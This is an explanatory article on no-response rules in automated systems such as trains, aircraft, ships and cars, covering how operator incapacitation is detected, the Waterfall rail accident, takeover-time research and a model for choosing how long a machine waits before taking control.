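# When a human operator does not respond: passing control to a second person or an automatic fallback

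## What a no-response rule is

A no-response rule specifies in advance what happens when an automated system needs a person to act and the person does not. In the simplest case, a machine needs a decision, a chime sounds, a question appears on a screen, and nobody answers. Something will happen next, even if the machine only carries on as before. The rule determines what happens and after how long.

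Engineers have built no-response rules into trains, where a dead man's switch applies the brakes if the driver lets go, and into ships, where an alarm on the bridge calls other officers if the one on watch stops responding. Some small aircraft can now land themselves when the pilot collapses. Automation has made these rules more necessary, because a lapse soon shows in the aircraft's path when a pilot is flying by hand but may not show for a long time when the pilot is mostly watching an autopilot. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that wrong control actions became rarer as automated systems took over direct control, while failures to step in when needed became more common. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little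 to do".

### The parts of the rule

The operator is the person responsible for the system at a given moment. A no-response rule starts with a trigger, which may be an event that calls for a decision (such as an aircraft heading for a hillside) or a long period without input from the operator. The trigger sets off a prompt, which is a signal for the operator to act or show that they are present. In a car that drives itself part of the time, the usual prompt is a transition demand, also called a takeover request, which signals the driver to take back control. The waiting time runs from the prompt until control, or the alarm, passes to a second person or an automatic fallback.

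Control can pass to a person or to a machine. A backup operator is a second person whom the system calls when the operator does not respond. An automatic fallback is what the machine does by itself when no person responds. Either way, the rule needs an end state, which is the condition in which it leaves the system, such as an aircraft on a runway or a closed valve. For an automated road vehicle, the end state is a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue. Finally, control returns to a person, who may be the original operator, now awake but unaware of what the machine has done in the meantime.

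Some rules are very short. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a system for combat aircraft that gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts a collision with the ground. A pilot who pulls up hard keeps control. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. The rule has no backup operator because there would be no time to call one.

An airliner in cruise has more time, so its no-response rule can include more steps. Aircraft manufacturers have approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency about flights on which one pilot sits at the controls during cruise while the other rests. In *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, a study for that agency, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) write that if the pilot at the controls falls ill, onboard systems must detect it, alert the resting pilot, and keep the aircraft safe until that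 pilot can take over. This rule combines an automatic fallback with a backup operator. A fallback that only holds course and altitude does not land the aircraft, so if the second pilot never arrives, the aircraft eventually runs out of fuel.

### Reasons for silence

A silent operator may be dead, asleep, out of the room, busy, or content with how things are going, and what helps in one case can be useless or harmful in another.

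Incapacitation is a loss of fitness that keeps an operator from doing the job. Roelen and colleagues classify it as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. An epileptic seizure is total, while a partially incapacitated pilot can still do some of the tasks. Lack of oxygen can be subtle, slowing a pilot's reactions and clouding their judgement. Medical incapacitation in flight is rare, at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, but nobody reports the partial cases systematically, so the full number is unknown. In a 1991 worldwide survey of airline pilots, stomach and bowel trouble accounted for 58.4% of cases. A pilot with food poisoning can often say so, but repeating a prompt to an unconscious pilot won't revive them and uses up time that the backup operator or the fallback needs.

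The backup must also be protected from whatever disabled the operator. A single event that disables both is called a common-cause failure. In the 2005 Helios Airways accident, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots, so passing control to the second would not have helped.

A sleeping operator counts as fully incapacitated, but a loud enough prompt will wake them. They are not fit for duty at once because of sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance that can follow waking. An operator who is merely absent is fit but has to get back to the controls. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, compare the longest time the operator could need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act with the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe alone. The operator may leave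 only while the automation's time is longer. They estimate that the operator needs roughly 20 minutes if the crew is asleep and 1 minute if the crew is awake but doing something else. By these estimates, if the automation can keep the ship safe for five minutes, an officer doing paperwork in the next room is an adequate safeguard, but an officer asleep in bed is not.

A distracted operator is present and able to act but is attending to the wrong thing. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 became preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear indicator and did not notice the aircraft gradually descending into the Florida Everglades. A distracted operator needs a prompt strong enough to get their attention, but an overloaded operator may need a task taken away instead. Under very high workload, as Olson explains, people tend to fix on a few conspicuous cues and ignore the rest, so another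 alarm either adds to the load or goes unheard. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, suggests that automation might take control for a while to "buy time" for the person to recover, and adds that measuring workload quickly and reliably is itself a problem. Startle, the brief confusion after a sudden shock, passes by itself, so waiting a few seconds may be enough if the situation allows it.

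A broken link causes silence whatever the operator's condition. If a ship supervised from a control centre ashore loses communications, the prompt may never have reached the operator, or the operator's answer may have been lost. Repeating the prompt over the same link is then pointless, and the people ashore may believe they are still in charge.

Some operators hear and understand the prompt but decide not to do what it asks, either refusing outright or judging it best to leave things alone. Airliners, for example, carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and pilots should start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. According to Inagaki, the system occasionally gives an unnecessary instruction, and pilots may disregard one if they are certain it is wrong. A sensor that registers only control movements cannot distinguish such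 a pilot from one who has fainted. A "no" button easily removes much of this ambiguity, because an operator who disagrees can press it instead of keeping still.

### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Even with such a button, designers must decide how the machine should treat an operator who presses nothing. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if a person tells it to, so silence counts as a no. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it, so silence counts as permission. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) trace management by exception to factory management, quoting Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant has already marked the exceptions. In the mid-1970s, researchers applied the idea to people who supervise machines.

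*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the standard ten-level scale from full human control to full automation. The table paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 version. The last column is added here and follows from the definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | What follows if the person stays silent |
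|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
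| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Does everything alone and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

If the operator does not respond, for example because they are unconscious, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 6 is the only level whose definition includes a waiting time. The ground-collision system for combat aircraft is a level 6 system.

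The scale has limits as a design tool. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single line from human to computer makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design can have a lot of both. For a no-response rule, the scale also has no place for a backup operator and leaves the length of the "limited time" open. Sheridan was still asking in 2014 how long automation should wait before "seizing control".

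Pilots tend to prefer management by consent. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, they most often gave control as their main reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was of low importance. The main argument for management by exception is speed. Inagaki reports a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

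Inagaki also modelled an engine failure during take-off, where the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, judge it, decide and begin to brake. The mathematical model allowed for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation and the consequences of late decisions. It showed that the pilot should have authority well below the speed at which the aircraft is committed to flying, but that the computer should have it very close to that speed if the pilot may hesitate. The result covers one decision under stated assumptions, but it counts against any policy of always waiting for human approval.

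Exception also has a weakness, because silence is poor evidence of agreement. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a study of military systems that propose targets, divides meaningful human control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. A person who lets a veto window close may have lacked any of these, and most of the reasons for silence listed above mean that the person lacked at least one. A smaller drawback is discomfort. In the experiment behind *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets with help from drones. Both the consent and veto modes lowered stress and workload compared with less automated modes, but stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent, and some participants disliked having the drone choose first.

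An explicit yes is better evidence than silence, but by less than one might hope. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each containing a conflict between what air traffic control or the automation was about to do and what the flight required. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the action.

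### Double control and freezing

A no-response rule can fail in two opposite ways. One is double control, in which two people, or a person and a machine, steer the same system at the same time. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally switched the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot steered the aircraft upward, and it stalled and crashed.

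Freezing means that nobody acts, either because each party waits for another or because the situation overwhelms the operator. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell whether the automatic controls were already correcting a fault. The supervisors were unsure whether stepping in would interfere, so they frequently let the fault grow.

If the waiting time is short, the machine may take over just as the operator begins to act, but a longer wait gives the trouble more time to grow. Dekker and Woods found the same problem when they put air traffic controllers through simulated incidents in which aircraft chose their own routes. Stepping in early was hard to justify, but a controller who stepped in late had to take over partway through a situation that might already be getting worse.

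## Detecting that the operator is not responding

A no-response rule cannot start until a device or a person detects that the operator has stopped responding. The detector can miss a real case, leaving an unconscious driver in charge of a train, or raise a false alert about an operator who is well. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer cases but raises more false alerts.

Most detectors check for a sign that normally accompanies an operator's fitness, such as pressure on a pedal, a recent switch press, open eyes or a sensible answer. Hardly any measure fitness itself. Detectors that rely on a sign give the wrong result when an unfit operator still produces it or a fit one doesn't.

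### The dead man's switch and the Waterfall accident

The dead man's switch on a train is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. In the simplest designs, it acts as soon as the driver lets go, without a prompt first.

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-carriage train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney in New South Wales (NSW), with 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard in the rear cab. It accelerated downhill at full power, entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, and overturned. The driver and six passengers died. The official accident report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found a high probability that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. A pathologist had found that the driver's arteries were severely blocked.

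The train had a dead man's pedal, which passed its tests after the accident. The driver had to hold it in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure would trigger the brakes. On the trains that investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons. A heavy person's resting legs could supply that force, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators put police volunteers of the same height and weight in a simulator and had them act as if asleep or unconscious. With both feet well forward on the pedal, a person of more than 110 kg held it in position without trying.

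The railway had known of the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal, as would jamming his feet under the cab heater. In 1991 the manufacturer conceded that leg weight could theoretically hold the pedal if the driver weighed more than 115 kg. According to Railway Gazette, three successive safety reports confirmed the problem with the heater, and the railway filed and forgot them. The ATSB, Australia's national transport safety investigator, had also noted in an earlier accident investigation that the weight of a lower leg can keep a pedal at the correct pressure.

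Some drivers defeated the pedal by wedging the handle of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 of the other cars they sampled at random. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the controls, a known problem with dead man's switches according to Roelen and colleagues, so comfort affects whether the device works.

The guard, the other safeguard, had an emergency brake, but he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, which was too late. He could infer little from speed alone, because 77 of the 209 trains that passed in the week up to the accident had exceeded the highest average speed the limits allowed. He also knew the driver as a cautious man. Nobody had trained guards to recognise a runaway train, and their lower standing discouraged some of them from challenging a driver.

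### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, requires the driver to act repeatedly instead of keeping steady pressure on a control. After a set time it shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes, unless the driver does something that restarts the cycle. The prompt, waiting time and automatic fallback together form a complete no-response rule.

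The Waterfall train had no vigilance device. It crashed about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and only devices that adjust to the train's speed and how the driver uses the controls can finish their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the official inquiry concluded that a device of this kind, already in use on other trains in the state, would have braked in time. The train needed to slow by only about 10 km/h to stay upright. The state government later announced it would fit vigilance devices to the whole fleet.

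The NSW Ministry of Transport report warns against relying on vigilance devices alone, because a train can reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest cycle. The ATSB had doubted that the devices would work as well on busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers have a lot to do. A train is better protected with both a pedal and a vigilance device than with only one of them. The pedal reacts at once if the driver slides off it. The vigilance device reacts more slowly, but a limp leg is less likely to keep it from triggering.

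Something other than an attentive driver can reset a vigilance device. US rules, reproduced by FindLaw, have required alerters since 2017 on all leading locomotives that run faster than 25 mph. The alerter must have a manual reset and must also restart its cycle when the driver moves controls such as the throttle. This spares a busy driver from pressing a button unnecessarily, but it also means that any such movement restarts the cycle, even if the driver is not paying attention. US accident investigators found that some inputs can reset the timer without showing that the crew member is still engaged, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

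In one case, the input came from automatic equipment. After a head-on collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) warned freight railways that the horn sequencer on a small number of Union Pacific locomotives also reset the alerter. Once the driver pressed a switch, the sequencer sounded the long-long-short-long signal for level crossings, and these blasts reset the alerter. If the driver had fallen asleep just after pressing the switch, the alarm would have been delayed. Union Pacific has since modified the locomotives.

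The device can also become less effective as drivers come to operate it out of habit, without attending to it, according to Roelen and colleagues, who draw on a 2006 study by Oman and Liu. A drowsy driver might then keep resetting the alarm, though how often this happens is uncertain. In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (2024), Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which drivers respond less to an alert because it sounds too often, and did not observe it. However, they had only a few participants in short simulator trials, and they recommended further observation on working locomotives. Their result is also compatible with the earlier finding, since a driver can answer every alarm promptly without thinking about the track.

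### Activity monitors in the cockpit

Some airliners monitor the crew's use of the controls, much as a dead man's pedal does. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor registers when a pilot last used any of several controls, including the autopilot panel, the flight computer keypads and the microphone switch. If nobody uses any of these for a set time, the message PILOT RESPONSE appears on the crew's alert display. The message does not appear below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out, so the monitor is suited to long, quiet cruise flight and does not help if a pilot collapses on approach.

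Cruise is also the phase when a pilot's inactivity is least informative, because the autopilot is flying and an alert pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. Airbus ran into this problem in the early 2000s with its Electronic Pilot Activity Monitor, which was based on the assumption that pilots who are dozing off interact less with the aircraft. After a period without input, the monitor gave a visual alert, followed a minute later by an audible alarm. Cabon and colleagues tested it with 28 pilots on 28 flights. According to a summary by Roelen and colleagues, pilot input alone was not enough to identify a tired pilot reliably, and the monitor might need a further measure such as eye movement.

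An unfit pilot may also move the controls a lot, so a monitor that counts control movements could record the pilot as active. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes a Boeing 737 first officer who had a seizure during an approach. He screamed, pushed the right rudder pedal all the way down and slumped over the control column, and the aircraft descended to 1,000 feet above the ground before flight attendants could pull him off.

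A better monitor would check whether the pilot's input makes sense. Researchers have proposed systems that compare the pilot's actions with the flight path, weather and terrain, and issue an advisory and then a warning if they do not match. Such a system could in principle detect a confused pilot as well as an unresponsive one. None had entered service when Roelen and colleagues wrote in 2024.

### Cameras and body sensors

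The alternative is to measure the person directly. Roelen and colleagues went through the main methods and found serious practical trouble with each.

- **Heart rate.** Electrodes on the chest are the most accurate, but muscle movement disturbs the signal, and even talking can do it. A wristband is less intrusive and less accurate. A camera can estimate heart rate from the face if the pilot looks towards it in suitable light.
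- **Eye tracking.** Closed eyes, staring and changes in the pupils can indicate sleep or distraction. Sunglasses, changing light and drooping eyelids all interfere, and calibration can take anything from a few seconds to about an hour.
- **Brain activity.** Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, can distinguish concentration from dozing. The full equipment needs 64 or more electrodes, usually with gel, though simpler versions fit into headphones. An infrared method that measures oxygen in the brain's blood is more robust but slow.

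Most of these sensors come from hospitals and laboratories. Melchor Antunano of the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that sensors designed for use on the ground give noisier signals in an aircraft (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). Seat sensors and radar can pick up some of the same signs without touching the pilot, but they too would have to prove robust in flight.

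Even with a clean signal, the designer must choose how sensitive to make the system. If it reacts to small changes, it gives many false warnings. If it waits for strong evidence, Roelen and colleagues write, the pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the warning comes. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, concluded that no available algorithm could reliably detect incapacitation in flight from body signals. The Federal Railroad Administration sponsored simulator research from 2022 to 2024 on systems that monitor the train driver's state, and the researchers saw potential but called for further refinement. Carmakers are further along, and some cars already check whether the driver is available.

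Body sensors also raise a privacy problem, because they collect medical data. Roelen and colleagues read European data protection law and national confidentiality rules as forbidding the use of a person's medical data outside medical treatment or an approved scientific study. On that reading, the law could prevent any monitoring of vital signs by medical devices. Pilots could also prevent it by refusing, and they have a reason to refuse, because a sensor that recorded every flight could expose a condition they had kept quiet about. Of the 39 incapacitations that DeJohn and colleagues examined, 16 led the authorities to deny the pilot a medical certificate. Fear of losing their licences already leads pilots to hide mental health problems, and Roelen and colleagues say that medical examiners miss at least half of these.

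In reply, Roelen and colleagues propose recording only what is strictly necessary, with robust safeguards for confidentiality. An aircraft might, for example, analyse the pilot's heartbeat on board and store nothing. This would address pilots' fear of losing their licences, but it would not settle the legal objection if the law restricts the use of medical data as well as its storage. Activity monitors largely avoid this legal problem because a record of switch presses is not a medical file.

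### One pilot judging another

In today's two-pilot cockpits, the main detector is the other pilot. Airlines train crews in the two-communication rule, under which a pilot should suspect that a colleague is subtly incapacitated if the colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft is also departing significantly from its normal flight path. A reply alone is not enough, because a confused pilot may answer cheerfully but make no sense.

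A colleague will usually notice a total collapse, but subtle cases take longer to detect. In 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen simulated a subtle or partial loss of function in one pilot. Detection took from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, averaging 1.5 minutes. DeJohn and colleagues add that a quarter of the simulator sessions ended in a crash. The crews said afterwards that they would not have let this happen in a real aircraft.

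Crews did far better in a larger set of exercises, in which Chapman analysed more than 1,300 simulator sessions where the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers judged that 2 out of 800 sessions would have ended in an accident when nothing else was wrong, and 8 out of 500 when a major aircraft system failed at the same time. However, these crews knew that an incapacitation would happen at some point in each session. The contrast with the 1971 result suggests that crews cope much better when they expect an incapacitation, which they do not on an ordinary flight.

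Rank makes detection even harder. In *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, Besco (1990), a retired American Airlines captain, points out that captains constantly check their copilots, while a copilot who doubts the captain takes a professional risk. He recommends a detailed briefing before each critical phase, so that the copilot can judge the captain's flying against an agreed plan. The Waterfall guard had no such standard for judging the driver, since trains often ran too fast on that stretch. Besco also wants airlines to protect copilots who speak up. American's manual made the copilot responsible for warning the captain of danger, however often the captain ignored the advice.

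Simons and colleagues regard the second pilot as the main protection against subtle incapacitation, because the affected pilot may deny the problem or be unaware of it. Proposals to use only one pilot during cruise would remove that protection for hours at a time. The automatic methods that might replace the second pilot's judgement are still experimental.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

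A detector's usefulness depends on how common the condition is. The figure of 0.45 incapacitations per million flight hours comes from DeJohn and colleagues, who counted 39 total incapacitations on US airlines in nearly 86 million flight hours from 1993 to 1998. They also found 11 partial incapacitations, a kind they suspect often goes unreported. The only two accidents in their data came from these 11 cases, and a detector built to recognise unconsciousness would not have prevented either. In one, a captain's contact lenses distorted his judgement of height, and in the other an exhausted crew crashed a cargo aircraft on approach.

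The risk rises with age. Roelen and colleagues estimated the rate of sudden and complete incapacitation from death rates and hospital admissions for heart disease in the general population, adjusted because pilots are healthier than average. Their estimate is 0.001 to 0.06 cases per million hours for pilots aged 25 to 44, and 0.06 to 1.04 for those aged 55 to 64. The ranges are wide, but the upper estimate is about 17 times as high for the older group. Medical examinations cannot remove this risk. DeJohn, Mills and colleagues compared airline pilots who had become incapacitated in flight with others who had not, and found that known heart conditions did not reliably predict which pilots would be affected.

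Pilots report far higher rates. In late 2023, Roelen and colleagues surveyed European pilots through airlines and unions and obtained 6,300 usable responses. On average, respondents had taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the American rate. They had noticed subtle incapacitation once every 435 hours.

The survey is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Pilots chose whether to take part, and those with an incident to report or strong views on one-pilot flying may have been more willing. Another 4,646 people started the questionnaire but gave up well before the end. Respondents estimated totals for their whole careers from memory, and a few very large answers raised the averages, including one that implied more than 13 takeovers a year for total incapacitation. Many respondents also used the word "incapacitation" more loosely than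 doctors do. Of the 4,161 who described the problem clearly enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue, often a colleague who had fallen asleep.

That last result is probably the most useful for designers. Official counts of medical emergencies leave out most cases of pilots falling asleep, so a cockpit detector may well have to catch sleep much more often than heart attacks. Roelen and colleagues therefore want detectors for one-pilot cruise to cover severe fatigue.

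### Why the first alert should be a prompt

Because pilot incapacitation is rare, most alerts from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a detector never misses an incapacitated pilot and gives only one false alert in 10,000 flight hours. Over a million hours, it will give 100 false alerts and, at the American rate of incapacitation, 0.45 true ones, so only about one alert in 220 will be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could give at most one false alert in about 2.2 million hours.

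The result depends heavily on what counts as incapacitation. If the pilots' own figure of one total incapacitation per 10,000 hours were correct, half of the alerts would be right, but an aircraft that took control at every alert would still take it from a fit pilot half of the time.

A false prompt does little harm by comparison. Survey respondents had flown about 9,300 hours on average. A pilot with that much experience would have had roughly one false alert in a career and could have dismissed it by pressing a button. An alert would also wake a sleeping pilot. The first alert should therefore prompt the operator to respond without transferring control.

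Silence after the prompt is much stronger evidence of incapacitation than the alert itself. The table continues the example, assuming that a fit pilot misses one prompt in 100, that each miss is independent of the last, and that an incapacitated pilot never answers.

| Stage | True cases per million hours | False cases per million hours | Share of cases that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 0.45 | 100 | 0.4% |
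| One unanswered prompt | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| Two unanswered prompts | 0.45 | 0.01 | 98% |

The two-communication rule follows the same logic by requiring two failed exchanges before a pilot suspects that the other is incapacitated. In practice, the second prompt adds less than the table indicates, because a pilot who misses the first is more likely to miss the second. Simons and colleagues discuss a pilot who is alone at the controls and urgently needs the toilet. That pilot is fit but could miss both prompts.

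An operator may also respond to a prompt without being fit to stay in control. A partially incapacitated pilot may still press a button, just as a drowsy train driver can reset an alarm out of habit. A prompt that requires a little thought, such as reading back an altitude, would be a better test, though it would interrupt a busy pilot for longer. Each further prompt also takes time, and at Waterfall there were only about 70 seconds between full power and the crash.

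## Setting how long to wait

A short waiting time risks taking control from an operator who was about to act, and a long one leaves nobody in charge of the system if the operator is unconscious. No waiting time avoids both errors, because some operators who are able to act are slow to respond.

### The latest safe moment

However a designer weighs these errors, the waiting time cannot exceed the time until harm minus the time the fallback needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry 300 metres ahead, which it will hit in 10 seconds. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3 seconds at full speed, so the brakes must come on within 7 seconds. From this the designer must subtract the time the sensors take to recognise the lorry and start the prompt, plus a margin for error. If the system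 calls a backup operator before the fallback, that person's response must fit into the same 7 seconds.

The machine can wait longer for a response if it acts cautiously in the meantime. If the car brakes to half its speed as soon as the prompt sounds, the driver has about 17 seconds instead of 7. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a similar approach for autonomous ships, in which the ship makes one cautious manoeuvre after the alert and a human can override it at any moment. However, a car that slows unnecessarily may surprise the driver behind.

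### How long people take

Most of the evidence on response times comes from cars. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the transition demand to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found no single figure that fits all situations. The largest data set it cites comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects the fact that they had little need to hurry.

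Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, and the table gives the average differences. The differences for closed eyes, visual prompts, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The prompt is only visual, with no sound or vibration | 1.41 s longer |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
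| The driver's eyes were closed | 1.19 s longer |
| There is other traffic | 0.49 s longer |
| The driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 s longer |
| The driver can anticipate the prompt | 0.54 s shorter |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |

Drivers' age had no consistent effect on how long they took to respond, but urgency had a large effect. Drivers who had more time responded more slowly, checking the mirrors or adjusting their seat first. Adding five seconds to the waiting time therefore adds less than five seconds of safety margin.

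When setting the waiting time, the slow responses matter more than the average. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), the paper on the same experiment, reports that drivers busy with another task were slower and varied more. If the system waited only about the average time, it would take control from a large share of drivers who were able to drive.

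Published averages also leave out some of the people a no-response rule is for. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mean excludes drivers who never reacted, and that crash risk depends on rare extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They warn against using their results to set a safe waiting time. Most of the studies also tested the same people more than once, which probably makes the averages too short for a driver facing a first, unexpected demand. Simulators may make the averages too long, since nobody in them is in danger. Liang and colleagues reanalysed data from four manufacturers' real cars and found an average of only 1.14 seconds.

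The danger can continue after a driver's first input. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision, meaning the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Many of these drivers acted without any prompt, so the figures do not give a waiting time, but they show that a driver needs time to finish the manoeuvre as well as to start it.

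Liang and colleagues call this extra time a takeover buffer. They add it to the predicted takeover time to get the time budget, which runs from the transition demand to the point where the automation reaches its limit. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets implied an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Experiments have often used a budget of 7 seconds, although some researchers found that this left drivers poorly aware of the traffic around them. When the budget is very long, a driver who sees no reason for the early demand may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve and then gradually worsen as the budget grows, but nobody has yet measured which budget gives the best outcomes.

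On a ship, the person may have to walk to the controls first. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 qualified ship's captains how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls them. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. The emergency average is nearly three times the 1 minute that Rødseth and colleagues estimated for a crew that is awake.

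The captains reported taking 3.1 minutes on average for the most stressful call they could remember, when they had 8.1 minutes available. A captain who needed 10 minutes would have been too late, even though the average was well within the time available. Experience made almost no difference to the answers. The sample is small and the times come from memory, so the figures are better as a rough guide to scale than as a basis for setting an alarm.

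### Weighing a needless takeover against delay

A fixed time limit can cause trouble even in an office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that needed a decision waited indefinitely for its user, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the assistants decide for themselves after five minutes without a reply, and one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

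Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation based on the likely quality of the person's and the machine's decisions, the chance of an answer by a given moment, and the growing harm from delay. The calculation can also include accepting a small disadvantage to gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting once. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that such calculations could govern today's AI agents if they also account for irreversible actions and unavailable people.

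A simpler model is enough to show the trade-off. The expected cost of a waiting time T is

L(T) = (1 − p)(1 − F(T))C + pD(T)

Here p is the chance that the operator is unable to act, and F(T) is the share of able operators who respond within T seconds. C is the loss from a needless takeover, and D(T) is the harm that builds up during the wait if the operator is unable to act. The first term is the expected loss from taking control from someone who would have responded, which shrinks as T grows. The second term is the expected harm from waiting for someone who will never respond, and it increases with T.

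The numbers in this example are invented. Let able operators' response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 seconds, so that a share e^(−T/3) of them are still silent after T seconds. A needless takeover costs 1, and each second of delay with an unable operator does harm of 1. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

T = 3 ln((1 − p) / 3p)

For p = 0.01 the best wait is about 10.5 seconds, and for p = 0.1 it is about 3.3 seconds.

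| Waiting time | Able operators still silent | Chance that a silent operator is unable to act (p = 0.01) | Expected cost, p = 0.01 | Expected cost, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 s | 37% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 5 s | 19% | 5% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 10 s | 3.6% | 22% | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| 20 s | 0.1% | 89% | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The third column shows how continued silence makes it more likely that the operator is unable to act. Out of 1,000 prompts, 10 reach an operator who is unable to act and 990 reach one who is able. After ten seconds, the 10 are still unanswered, and so are about 35 of the 990. The chance that a silent operator is unable to act is therefore 10 in 45, or about 22%, up from 1% at the start.

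Given these harms, the machine should take over when that chance reaches 25%, whatever it was at the start. At 25%, waiting one more second adds as much expected harm as it prevents by avoiding needless takeovers. If the chance starts at 10%, it reaches 25% in 3.3 seconds; if it starts at 1%, it takes 10.5 seconds. If the chance is already 25% when the prompt sounds, perhaps because a camera has detected the driver slumping, the machine should take over immediately.

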